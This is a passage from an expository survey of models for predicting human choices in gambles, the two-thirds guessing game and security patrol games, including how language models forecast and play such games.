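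These percentages make the models look more alike than they are, because a model that predicts a 55% majority counts as fully correct when the real majority is 95%. The differences are much larger when the task is to predict the share of people choosing each gamble. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that prospect theory explained 45.6% of the variation in people's choices across all of choices13k, while a neural network explained 73.8%.

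Peterson and colleagues traced most of the network's advantage to context. Expected utility and prospect theory both give a gamble the same value whatever the alternative. In the data, the value people placed on one gamble depended on the other, especially on the other gamble's payoffs. The mixture of theories in the table captures this by combining two utility curves, only one of which is loss-averse, and two ways of weighting probabilities, only one of which exaggerates small ones. How much it uses each depends on both gambles. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts a fixed share of choices for the worse one. It did almost as well as the unrestricted network, and a reader can follow how it makes its predictions.

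### Why the amount of data matters

The neural networks did well because they had about 9,000 problems to learn from. When they had only as many as earlier experiments had used, models designed by people tended to beat them. The learned version of prospect theory needed about a fifth of the training data to overtake the best handwritten formulas. Of the two versions of prospect theory, the cumulative one did better with little data, but the simpler one, despite its absurdity, did slightly better with more.

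Most people who need a forecast have data on far fewer than 9,000 problems. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition that tested what works with less data. The organisers published people's choices in 210 problems and asked for predictions in 60 new ones. The only one of the 20 entries that used no theory of human behaviour came 16th. The winner combined machine learning with an existing psychological model called BEAST. The winning entry predicted a new person's choice as well as the average choice of about 24 other people facing the same problem would. The entry without theory did as well as the average of about 15. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second, and its predictions weren't significantly worse than the winner's.

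BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools") assumes that people have a sense of the expected values but also imagine a few possible outcomes, and add the two together. As Agassi and Plonsky (2024) explain in *Beyond analytic bounds*, this replaces prospect theory's curves. Sometimes people imagine outcomes according to the stated probabilities. At other times they treat all outcomes as equally likely, think only of the worst, or care only about whether they win or lose. In the problem with the two machines, machine A's expected value is $3.55 higher. But if people treat the outcomes as equally likely, machine A averages $12.50 and machine B $22. If they think only of the worst outcome, machine A loses $1 and machine B pays $21. How often people choose machine A therefore depends on which outcomes they imagine.

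Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with cumulative prospect theory on 48 of the new problems, leaving out choices that people made after seeing the results of earlier ones. They then gave each model's predictions to a machine-learning program as an additional clue. The table shows the squared errors:

| Model | On its own | With machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
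| Prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |

Adding noise to prospect theory reduced its error by 86%, and replacing it with BEAST halved the remaining error. Without noise, prospect theory predicts that everyone will make the same choice, so its error is large whenever people are divided. A bias model therefore needs to describe accurately how much people's choices vary, as well as how they are biased.

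Prospect theory has done better elsewhere. In 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models on 19 sets of gambles, and a version of cumulative prospect theory performed best. They left out BEAST because it predicts by simulation and is hard to fit with standard methods. Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST included. Prospect theory was still the best on gambles that researchers had designed, but BEAST matched or beat it on randomly chosen gambles when predicting people whose choices had not been used to fit the models. A plausible reason is that researchers often design gambles to bring out a particular bias, and a random gamble may not bring out any.

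More recent work suggests that theory remains useful even when data are plentiful. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, tested the winning combination of BEAST and machine learning on two large datasets. It predicted people's choices better than both neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of purely behavioural models.

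A model trained on a large dataset can also learn the peculiarities of the people in it. Some of the choices in choices13k are surprisingly careless. When one gamble was clearly better, meaning it always offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff, people in an earlier laboratory study usually chose it 84% to 100% of the time, compared with 62% to 97% in choices13k. A neural network trained on the laboratory choices predicted the online ones badly. Researchers who compared the two datasets could close more than half of the gap by assuming that about 28% of the online workers were guessing and that the rest were noisier than the laboratory participants. A network trained on choices13k may therefore be learning, in part, how often people on Mechanical Turk don't pay attention.

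### Language models as forecasters

Large language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, including much of the research on human biases, so they might predict choices without special training. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The researchers described each of the 9,831 problems to the models and asked which gamble a person would choose.

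When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximises expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's real choices. By the paper's error figures, GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, while most people chose that gamble in about 74%. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose as if it were a participant. When they asked it what monkeys would choose, its predictions came closer to what humans do.

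Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions matched expected value less closely but still weren't accurate. GPT-4-Turbo's were the most accurate, with a correlation of 0.60 with people's choices. In some problems, it seems not to have used the probabilities at all.

GPT-4o's step-by-step predictions had a squared error of 0.164. The paper's figures imply that answering "50%" to every problem would have given an error of only about 0.05. Much of GPT-4o's error came from being too certain, because it gave a single answer for each problem and the researchers scored this as a forecast that everyone would choose the same way. Prospect theory without noise failed in the competition for the same reason. But excessive certainty alone wouldn't make the predictions favour expected value so consistently.

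The same study bears on whether people see each other as more rational than they are, which the philosophers' arguments about charity left open. Liu and colleagues used a 2017 experiment by Jern and colleagues, in which participants saw 47 choices that another person had made between groups of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. Choosing that sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. The participants' rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a hypothetical observer who assumes that people are noisily rational and updates by the rules of probability. When the options were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was at least 0.90. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

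Liu and colleagues conclude that language models share people's mistaken expectation that others will be rational. But none of the 47 choices involved risk, so they can't show whether observers expect others to handle a 5% chance correctly. They show only that observers expect others to take what they like better, which is usually true. A 2006 experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich is more relevant. They asked people to predict others' choices between gambles, and the predictions were closer to expected value than people's own choices were. People expected others to avoid or seek the same risks they did, but less strongly. So people seem to get the direction of each other's biases about risk right but underestimate their size. It is unclear whether they underestimate them as badly as GPT-4o did, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices between the choices13k gambles.

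Stronger language models have since replaced all five of these. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, which did best overall. The tasks included predicting people's answers to a personality survey and their moves in economic games, but not choices13k, so we can't tell from the results whether newer models still predict that people will maximise expected value. General-purpose models predicted the average response fairly well but underestimated how much people differ. This is a serious fault when uncommon behaviour matters, as with the one driver in fifty who doesn't stop.

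How a language model chooses for itself is also a poor guide to how it expects people to choose. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models from 2023 and 2024 classic questions of the kind Kahneman and Tversky used. On questions about preferences, including attitudes to risk, more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus answered four of the six preference questions as most people do, and the older Claude 2 only one. Yet Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, like other models they tested, was too ready to expect rational choices from people. This may be because textbooks discuss the classic questions and the usual human answers at length, whereas nobody has written about most of the random gambles in choices13k.

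Another approach is to train a language model directly on human choices. The largest such effort is Centaur, published in 2025. Researchers took Meta's language model Llama and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. They then tested it on experiments that differed from those in its training data. One put a familiar learning task inside a new story, another offered three slot machines to choose from, and a third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. Centaur predicted people's responses better than both the original Llama and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

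These results are impressive, because a model that had only memorised its training experiments would have failed on the logic questions. But a good score doesn't show why a model succeeds. For example, in a task with many repeated choices, a model can do quite well just by learning that people tend to repeat their earlier choices. Huang and colleagues also found that models of this type, which are trained on behavioural data, captured the range of human responses better than general-purpose models did, but were often worse at predicting what a particular person would do. Further training on more varied behavioural data could improve both, which suggests that the weakness in predicting individuals isn't inherent to the method.

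### From small stakes to serious ones

Participants in choices13k had very little to lose. According to *SimBench*, they received 10% of the winnings as a bonus, and a loss meant no bonus. Peterson and colleagues add that the payment depended on a single gamble, which the researchers picked at random at the end. In the problem with the two machines, someone who chose machine B gave up an average of 36 cents, and only if that problem was picked. The $1 loss on machine A would have cost them only the bonus. Any loss aversion in the data is therefore a response to losses that participants saw on a screen but never had to pay, and it may be stronger or weaker when the loss is real.

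Careless choices are reasonable when they cost so little, but it would be dangerous to base forecasts elsewhere on them. If 28% of online workers guess, about 14% of all choices go to the worse gamble for that reason alone. A self-driving car waiting to turn left, using a model that had learned this level of carelessness, would estimate at least a 14% chance that each oncoming driver would fail to stop for a yellow light. In the earlier example, turning was worthwhile only if that chance was below 0.5%, so the car would never turn in front of anyone.

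The dataset is also poorly suited to measuring rare behaviour, which often matters most when mistakes cause harm. If 2% of people would make a certain choice, there is a 72% chance that nobody in a group of 16 will make it. A model can predict thousands of such problems with a tiny average error without distinguishing a 2% chance from a 0.1% chance. In the example of the waiting car, whether the car should turn depended on that difference.

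Gambles on a screen also leave out most of what makes real decisions hard. Participants could read the exact probabilities and take their time. Drivers have to estimate the chance that the light will turn red, but they have had years of practice. Prospect theory may still describe how they handle that risk, as some traffic modellers assume, but its parameters would have to be estimated from data on drivers.

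The general findings are more likely to carry over than the numbers. People's choices depend on the alternatives, and a model that makes no allowance for noise will make badly overconfident predictions about all kinds of behaviour. In a 2025 paper, Plonsky and colleagues combined BEAST with machine learning, and their model predicted choices in unfamiliar experiments better than direct extrapolation from choices in other experiments did. Someone with only a little data from the road or the hospital may therefore do best to start with a psychological theory and use that data to correct it.

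## Guessing two-thirds of the average: predicting people who are predicting each other

Unlike the odds of a gamble, which stay the same whatever anyone thinks, many outcomes depend on what several people do when each is trying to predict the others. Economists study this with a game in which everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins a prize. If the average is 60, the target is 40.

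Economists often call this game a beauty contest, after a comparison by John Maynard Keynes (1936), quoted in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014). Keynes likened professional investors to newspaper readers who must pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, with a prize for the reader whose choice is closest to the average. Each reader is trying to work out what everyone else will pick, so a reader who wants to win shouldn't pick the faces they like best, or even the ones they think other people like best.

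### Why perfectly rational players choose 0

Even if everyone picks 100, two-thirds of the average is only 66.7, so a rational player has no reason to go higher. If all the players are rational and know this about each other, they expect an average of at most 66.7, so none of them should pick more than two-thirds of that, or 44.4. Repeating the argument lowers the limit to 29.6, then 19.8, then 13.2, and eventually towards 0. If players must pick whole numbers, only 0 is left after 11 rounds of this reasoning, according to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025). Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own number.

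Only the first step follows from a player's own rationality. Every later step also requires the player to believe that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. A player who expects an average of 36 and picks 24 is therefore doing what a rational-choice model predicts. The equilibrium of 0 also depends on what the players believe about each other, and picking 0 is a bad choice when they don't hold those beliefs. If a large group averages 36, the winning number is 24, so a player who picks 0 misses by 24 and loses to everyone who picked a number between 0 and 48.

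With only two players, the lower number always wins. If one picks 0 and the other 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, which is closer to 0. Neither player has to predict anything, since 0 is at least as good as any other number whatever the opponent does. Yet when Barak and Costa-Gomes gave 72 students two versions of the two-player game, only six picked 0 in both. So expecting others to pick high numbers is only part of why people pick them. Many also fail to find the best choice when it doesn't depend on anyone else.

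### How many steps people take

Rosemarie Nagel published the best-known experiments with the game in 1995. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives her participants' average first-round pick as 36.7. Newspapers and magazines later invited their readers to play. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity, ...* (Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues, 2002) reports averages of about 25 in Spain's *Expansión*, 22 in Germany's *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* and 19 in the *Financial Times*. Readers had more time to think than laboratory participants, and those who enjoy such puzzles were probably more likely to enter. Still, the winning numbers were about 17, 15 and 13, so anyone who picked 0 lost.

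A level-k model explains these results by assuming that each player takes a small, fixed number of steps of reasoning. Level-0 players pick at random, so they average 50. Level-1 players think everyone else is at level 0 and pick two-thirds of 50, which is 33.3. Level-2 players think everyone else is at level 1, and so on.

In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant called the cognitive-hierarchy model. Each player believes that nobody else thinks as many steps ahead, but correctly estimates the relative proportions of players at the levels below. The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, which depends only on the average number of steps. The three economists suggested 1.5 as a reasonable guess for that average. A level-2 player then expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects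 an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks two-thirds of that, 26.7.

| Level | Pick in the level-k model | Pick in the cognitive-hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random (average 50) | Random (average 50) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

A player does best by thinking one step further ahead than the typical player, and thinking further than that can make the guess worse. When the target is 24, the level-2 player in the level-k model misses by less than 2, while the level-1 and level-3 players both miss by about 9.

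### Predicting first moves in thousands of games

The two-thirds game makes it easy to see how far people reason, but a model that fits it may predict poorly in other games. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, collected 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games from ten earlier studies. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the others. The models included Nash equilibrium, level-k, cognitive hierarchy, and quantal response equilibrium, which is the noisy-rational model for games.

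Wright and Leyton-Brown had to modify Nash equilibrium before they could test it, because in 82% of the games at least one person made a choice to which every equilibrium gave a probability of zero. They added the assumption that players sometimes choose at random, and the model fitted best when the assumed rate of random choice was well over half. Even with this change, it predicted worse than every other model in eight of the ten studies.

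Models with noise predicted best in about half of the studies, and models with limited steps in most of the rest. A model with both, called quantal level-k, usually beat either kind alone, which suggests that people both make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little, and think only a few steps ahead. On the combined data, cognitive hierarchy assigned people's choices a probability about 10⁹⁰ times as high as random guessing did, and quantal level-k one about 10¹⁰⁹ times as high. These ratios are so large because they multiply together a small advantage on each of many choices. A simpler combination of noise and cognitive hierarchy, with two adjustable numbers instead of five, predicted slightly better than quantal level-k.

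The cognitive-hierarchy model fitted best when people were assumed to think an average of 0.70 to 0.76 steps ahead, about half the 1.5 steps that Camerer and his colleagues proposed. In the two-thirds game, the model predicts an average pick of about 33.5 if people think 1.5 steps ahead on average, and about 40.5 if they think 0.73 steps ahead. The first-round average in Nagel's experiments lies between these two predictions.

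In the quantal level-k model, about a third of people were at level 0. Level-2 players also treated level-1 players as much noisier than they were, with a rationality coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.16. This is the opposite of what researchers found with gambles, where people expected others to come closer to maximising expected value than they actually did. But Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that the low coefficient may represent players correctly expecting some of their opponents to choose at random, so it doesn't prove that people underestimate each other.

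For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected far more data: 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games. In each game, two players each chose between two options and could earn 1 to 50 cents. Participants faced a new opponent every time and saw no results until the end, so they could not learn from experience. The researchers scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network that learned to predict choices without any theory gets 100%.

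| Model | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.088 | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.163 | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.027 | 76.5% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with noise | 0.026 | 76.5% |
| The same, with risk aversion and possibly wrong beliefs about the opponent's noise | 0.018 | 86% |
| The same, with noise that varies between games | 0.011 | 96% |
| Neural network with no theory | 0.007 | 100% |

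Nash equilibrium had a larger squared error than random guessing because it usually predicts that everyone will make the same choice. Its score of 24% comes only from a second measure, which tests how well its predictions followed the differences between games.

Adding noise helped by far the most, raising the score from 24% to 76.5% even for a model whose players can think any number of steps ahead. Limiting those players to two steps then made no difference. That doesn't show that people reason without limit, because with only two options per player, further steps often lead back to the same choice. These games are therefore a weaker test of depth of reasoning than the two-thirds game. Letting players be wrong about how noisy their opponents are added another 7 percentage points.

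The last big improvement came when Zhu and colleagues kept the formulas of the two-step model but used neural networks to set the amount of noise for each game. Letting only the noise in players' own choices vary by game raised the score to 94%, and letting their beliefs about their opponents' noise vary too raised it to 96%. Choices were less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff, and noisier when the payoffs varied more or when finding the equilibrium took more steps.

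In a second experiment, 1,008 new participants played 500 new games. They took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that were harder by the researchers' formula, though the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. A forecaster who measures how noisy people's choices are in easy situations will therefore tend to be too confident about hard ones.

### What language models guess, and what they know about people

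Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the two-thirds game, including the argument for 0. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play the game, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to HSE University, where most of the researchers work. Teo's summary of the results says the models picked about 18 in a setting where people pick about 37. But *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* found that the models it tested reasoned at levels 0 to 1, below most people, so whether models reason further than people evidently depends on the model.

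Teo ran the game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Larger versions generally picked lower numbers, but the largest almost always picked 44.4, the highest number left after two rounds of the argument for 0. Each version's picks clustered around one or two numbers, and adding randomness to its answers only widened the clusters. People's picks, by contrast, are spread over several levels of reasoning.

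Teo concludes that the models are level-k players whose level comes from training and doesn't change as they play. The evidence that they don't adapt comes from a different game, in which four players repeatedly decide how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' stayed flat or rose. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) likewise found in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* that language models use human rules of thumb but apply them more rigidly than people do.

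Stronger models adapt much better. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against programs with exploitable patterns of play. The best models won more often than people did, apparently because they modelled the opponent in more detail.

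Results from BehaviorBench help separate how a model plays from what it expects of people. When Huang and colleagues asked models to play the first round of the two-thirds game, the picks of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra differed from people's by an average of 35.5 points. A model that always picked 0 would differ by this much if people averaged 35.5, so both models probably picked 0 nearly every time. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were closer, at about 19 points, and a small model trained on social-science data was closest, at about 10.

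The models also played against recorded picks by real people, after seeing the averages from earlier rounds. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often, in 17% of games, while the newer GPT-5.4 won only 8%, so a newer model isn't always better at this. Six equally good players would each win about 17% of the time, but Huang and colleagues don't give the size of the groups, so it is unclear whether the best models beat the average person.

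The models did much better when the researchers asked them to describe how a whole population would choose, instead of making a choice themselves. Across nine game situations, including this one, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error fell from 21.3 points to 5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 24.9 to 6.5. These models can predict quite well how people depart from equilibrium, even if their own play doesn't reflect it. This is more encouraging than Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o's predictions assumed too much rationality in gambles, although the tasks were different. To forecast people's choices with a language model, it is probably better to ask for the distribution of choices across a population than to have the model act as a player.

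### What people expect from language models

People who play against language models also have to predict them. In the three-player version, the students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Half of them picked a lower number against the models, 18 points lower on average. The students who were best at strategic reasoning accounted for most of the change. Those who picked 0 said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning* (Di Cagno and Lin, 2025) found something similar when the opponents were people with AI advice. Participants overestimated what the AI could do and reasoned further ahead as a result.

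The models in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment were ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, and both picked 50, the average for a level-0 player. The students who expected them to pick 0 were off by 50, but they won anyway. If a student picks 0 and the two models pick 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Any number below 50 would have won. Against nine such opponents, the target would have been 30, and a student who picked 0 would have lost. A mistaken forecast that does no harm in a small group can therefore lose the game in a larger one. That forecast would also be less mistaken today, given how GPT-5.4 seems to play.

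### Forecasts that change the result

Suppose a forecaster announces that the average will be 36, and all the players believe it. They all pick 24, so the average is 24 and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster announces 24 instead, everyone picks 16. Only a forecast of 0 can come true once everyone believes it. This is the best argument for the equilibrium, and it explains why predicting 0 can still be useful even though it poorly predicts what people do at first. A forecast based on how people behave may be accurate as long as the players don't know about it, but not if they all act on it.

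Experience affects players much as an announcement does. If they see an average of 36 and then all pick two-thirds of the latest average each round, the next averages will be 24, 16, 10.7 and 7.1. In Nagel's experiments, picks also fell over repeated rounds, though not all the way to 0. Forecasts based on first-round data will therefore be too high for experienced players. The equilibrium forecast of 0 is too low for beginners but gets closer as they learn.

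Information about the particular group helps a great deal. When Huang and colleagues gave language models a person's earlier picks and the group averages, most general-purpose models predicted the person's next pick with an average error of about 11 points. When the models predicted a first pick from the person's behaviour in other games, the error was 20 to 30 points. Some of this difference is probably because picks vary less in later rounds. But to win a later round, a player has to estimate how fast the group is learning, and neither the equilibrium nor a fixed number of reasoning steps provides that estimate.

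## Guards and attackers: planning patrols against human opponents

In the two-thirds game, a player who picks 0 because perfectly rational people would do so usually loses to people who aren't perfectly rational. Equilibrium play doesn't carry this risk in a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The equilibrium strategy is to pick each move at random with equal probability. Against any opponent, this wins, draws and loses equally often, so it scores 0 on average.

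Every game of this kind has a value, which is the average payoff a player can guarantee by playing the equilibrium strategy. Against a rational opponent the player averages exactly that value, and against an opponent who makes mistakes the player averages at least that much. It is therefore safe to plan for a rational opponent even if the real one is not.

But equilibrium play may win nothing from a weak opponent. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper then earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, paper loses every round. An opponent might even play rock at first to set this trap. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes this kind of deception from mistakes in the player's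 model of the opponent, and argues that a player needs protection against both.

McCracken and Bowling set a limit on how much to risk, then choose the strategy that does best against the predicted opponent within that limit. Against the opponent who favours rock, a player could play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This earns 0.17 points per round if the forecast is right and loses at most 0.33 on average if it is wrong, so the player gets two-thirds of the possible gain for a third of the risk. Their algorithm raises the limit after good results and lowers it after bad ones. When they added it to 24 rock-paper-scissors programs that predict their opponents, 15 scored significantly better and none scored significantly worse.

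Searching through every strategy within a limit is impractical in a game as large as poker. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a faster way to strike the same balance, called a restricted Nash response. The planner imagines an opponent who follows the model with a certain probability, such as 75%, and otherwise plays whatever is best against the planner. The planner's equilibrium strategy in this altered game exploits the predicted weaknesses without leaving the planner badly exposed. The table shows the bets won per hand by strategies that played a weak poker program and seven other opponents. The first two strategies were designed to beat the weak program. A player who folded every hand would lose 0.75 bets per hand.

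| Strategy | Against the weak program | Worst result against the others |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | +2.17 | −0.70 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.58 | −0.05 |
| Near-equilibrium play | +0.09 | 0 |

The best response lost to all seven other opponents. Against the weak program, the restricted response won less than half as much as the best response, but still about six times as much as near-equilibrium play. Its worst loss was small.

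*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) added a check just before play. The program calculates how much the most damaging possible opponent could win against a planned strategy, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a set budget. Because this calculation doesn't use the model of the opponent, a bad model can reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the budget. In a simplified form of poker, the program gained 6.2 times as much as a method that waited for firm evidence of a weakness. Another method, which used the same forecasts but mixed equilibrium play with the best response, went over the budget by a factor of 13.6. The check works only in games small enough for a computer to search completely.

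### When the attacker's mistake hurts the defender

Police and park rangers can't guard everything, and an attacker who learns a fixed schedule can strike where nobody is on duty. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues describe the standard model of this problem in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013). In a security game, a defender with, say, three guards and eight targets chooses the probability of guarding each target, then places the guards at random according to those probabilities. The attacker knows the probabilities from watching the guards, but not where the guards will be on a given day. The attacker gets a reward for attacking an unguarded target and a penalty for attacking a guarded one. ARMOR, which schedules patrols at Los Angeles airport, and several similar systems used this model and assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

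That assumption would be as safe here as in rock-paper-scissors if the defender always lost exactly what the attacker gained, but the two sides often value targets differently. A poacher may care less about a distant herd because of the long walk, while the park loses just as much if the animals die. Suppose there are two targets, A and B. The defender loses 10 from a successful attack on A, 2 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if the attacked target is guarded.

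| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a guard (coverage) | 50% | 20% |
| Attacker's reward | 8 | 4 |
| Attacker's penalty | −4 | −2 |
| Attacker's expected value | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Defender's expected loss | 5.0 | 1.6 |

A perfectly rational attacker chooses target B. An attacker who mistakenly chooses target A gets 0.8 less, but the mistake also leaves the defender 3.4 worse off. If their interests were strictly opposed, the same mistake would have left the defender 0.8 better off.

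A planner who assumes the attacker is perfectly rational makes the problem worse. Certain that the attacker will choose B, the planner sees some of the guarding at A as wasted and moves it to B until the attacker only just prefers B, at about 46% coverage for A and 24% for B. If the attacker does choose B, the defender's expected loss falls to 1.5. But the two targets are now almost equally attractive, and the defender would lose 5.4 on average from an attack on A. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011), in *Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games*, accept that a perfectly rational attacker is a reasonable stand-in for a highly intelligent one, but warn that the resulting defence may fail against anyone who decides differently.

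*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) applies the idea of limited risk to games like this. Its planner assumes that the opponent usually responds rationally but sometimes does whatever is worst for the planner. Researchers on security games instead tried to predict what human attackers would do, and then debated whether this was worth the effort.

### Modelling attackers or limiting the damage

Yang and colleagues' first successful method, BRQR, assumes that attackers follow quantal response, the noisy-rational model for games. With a rationality coefficient of 0.76, which they estimated from earlier experiments, the model predicts that about 65% of attackers will choose target B and 35% target A. The defender's expected loss is then 2.8, compared with 1.6 under the assumption of perfect rationality. BRQR searches for the coverage that minimizes this loss.

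Yang and colleagues tested it with an online game based on Los Angeles airport's eight terminals. Participants saw eight gates, the chance of a guard at each, and what they would win or lose there, and then chose one to open. At least 80 people played against each plan. BRQR did significantly better than planning for perfect rationality in six of seven games. In all seven, it beat maximin, which plans for the attack that would hurt the defender most. Maximin's worst result was generally better than the other plans' worst results, but its average was poor because most participants didn't choose the most damaging attack.

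Plans based on prospect theory also did worse than BRQR, even after the researchers fitted the theory's parameters to people's choices in the game. These plans assumed that every attacker would choose the same gate, so the problem was probably that they left out the noise in people's choices, as it was for the gambles. A version that allowed for small errors performed closer to BRQR.

BRQR's own weakness was that it could leave an important gate too lightly guarded. In the seven games, a variant that predicts extra attacks on the least-guarded gate did about as well as BRQR. The researchers then compared the two methods in four more games, chosen because their plans differed greatly. In two of these, the defender would lose at least 6 points if the gate that BRQR guarded least was lost, and more than 10% of participants attacked it. The variant guarded that gate better, and no participants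 facing its plans attacked it.

Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, preferred not to forecast attackers' errors. Their method, MATCH, still assumes that the attacker will choose the best target, but limits the defender's losses if the attacker chooses another. In the version they tested, an attacker's mistake may not reduce the defender's payoff by more than it reduces the attacker's. The plan with 50% coverage at A and 20% at B breaks this rule, because choosing A lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.8 and the defender's by 3.4. MATCH would move guards to A until the two losses were equal, at about 59% coverage for A and 11% for B.

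In tests on 104 games with 363 people, MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in 44 games and significantly worse in six. The other 54 showed no significant difference, and Pita and colleagues included them when they said that MATCH did at least as well in over 90% of games. Much of the reason for MATCH's advantage was that quantal response predicted badly, with people's choices differing significantly from its forecast in 83 of the 100 newly created games. Refitting the coefficient separately for 15 games gave values from 0.01 to 1.39, so an estimate from one game was little use in another. Even with the refitted values, the forecasts were wrong in all 15, and MATCH was significantly better in eight and never significantly worse. However, the researchers had picked those 15 from games where BRQR had already done worse, which made this a hard test for it.

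A planner that relies on a forecast also tends to magnify the forecast's errors. If the model predicts that few people will attack a target, the planner leaves it almost unguarded, so the defender loses most where the model underestimates attacks. MATCH is partly protected from this because its plan doesn't depend on how common each mistake is.

### A better model of attackers

The next year, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, argued that the problem lay in what quantal response assumes people value. They kept the noise but replaced the expected value of each target with a simple score:

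Score = −9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

They estimated these weights from the choices of only 33 people in ten games. An extra 10 percentage points of coverage puts attackers off as much as losing about 2.7 points of reward. Unlike expected value, the score adds the chance of being caught to the payoffs instead of multiplying them. This makes little sense as a calculation of risk, but people comparing eight gates may well use a shortcut like it. In the earlier example, target A scores −2.57 and target B scores −0.79. The three models therefore make these forecasts:

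| Model of the attacker | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 0% | 100% |
| Quantal response | 35% | 65% |
| Weighted score with noise | 14% | 86% |

The weighted model passed a test of fit in 51 of 100 games, compared with 8 for quantal response. Nguyen and colleagues then used it to build a planner called SU-BRQR. In 22 games against online workers, SU-BRQR did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in one, with no clear difference in the other eight.

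Nguyen and colleagues also improved MATCH. They let it use the weighted score to measure how bad an attacker's mistake was, and used the weighted model to choose how strictly it should limit the damage. SU-BRQR beat this version in only five games and lost three. Most of SU-BRQR's advantage over the original MATCH therefore came from a better description of attackers, which also helps a robust planner, so that advantage does not settle the argument in favour of modelling.

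The two-target example shows how similar the two approaches can be. Suppose the defender has 70 percentage points of coverage to divide between A and B. The table shows how each method would divide them and the defender's expected loss against three kinds of attacker.

| Planning method | Coverage of A and B | Perfectly rational attacker | Attackers who follow the weighted model | Most damaging attacker |
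|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 46%, 24% | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| BRQR | 65%, 5% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| MATCH | 59%, 11% | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
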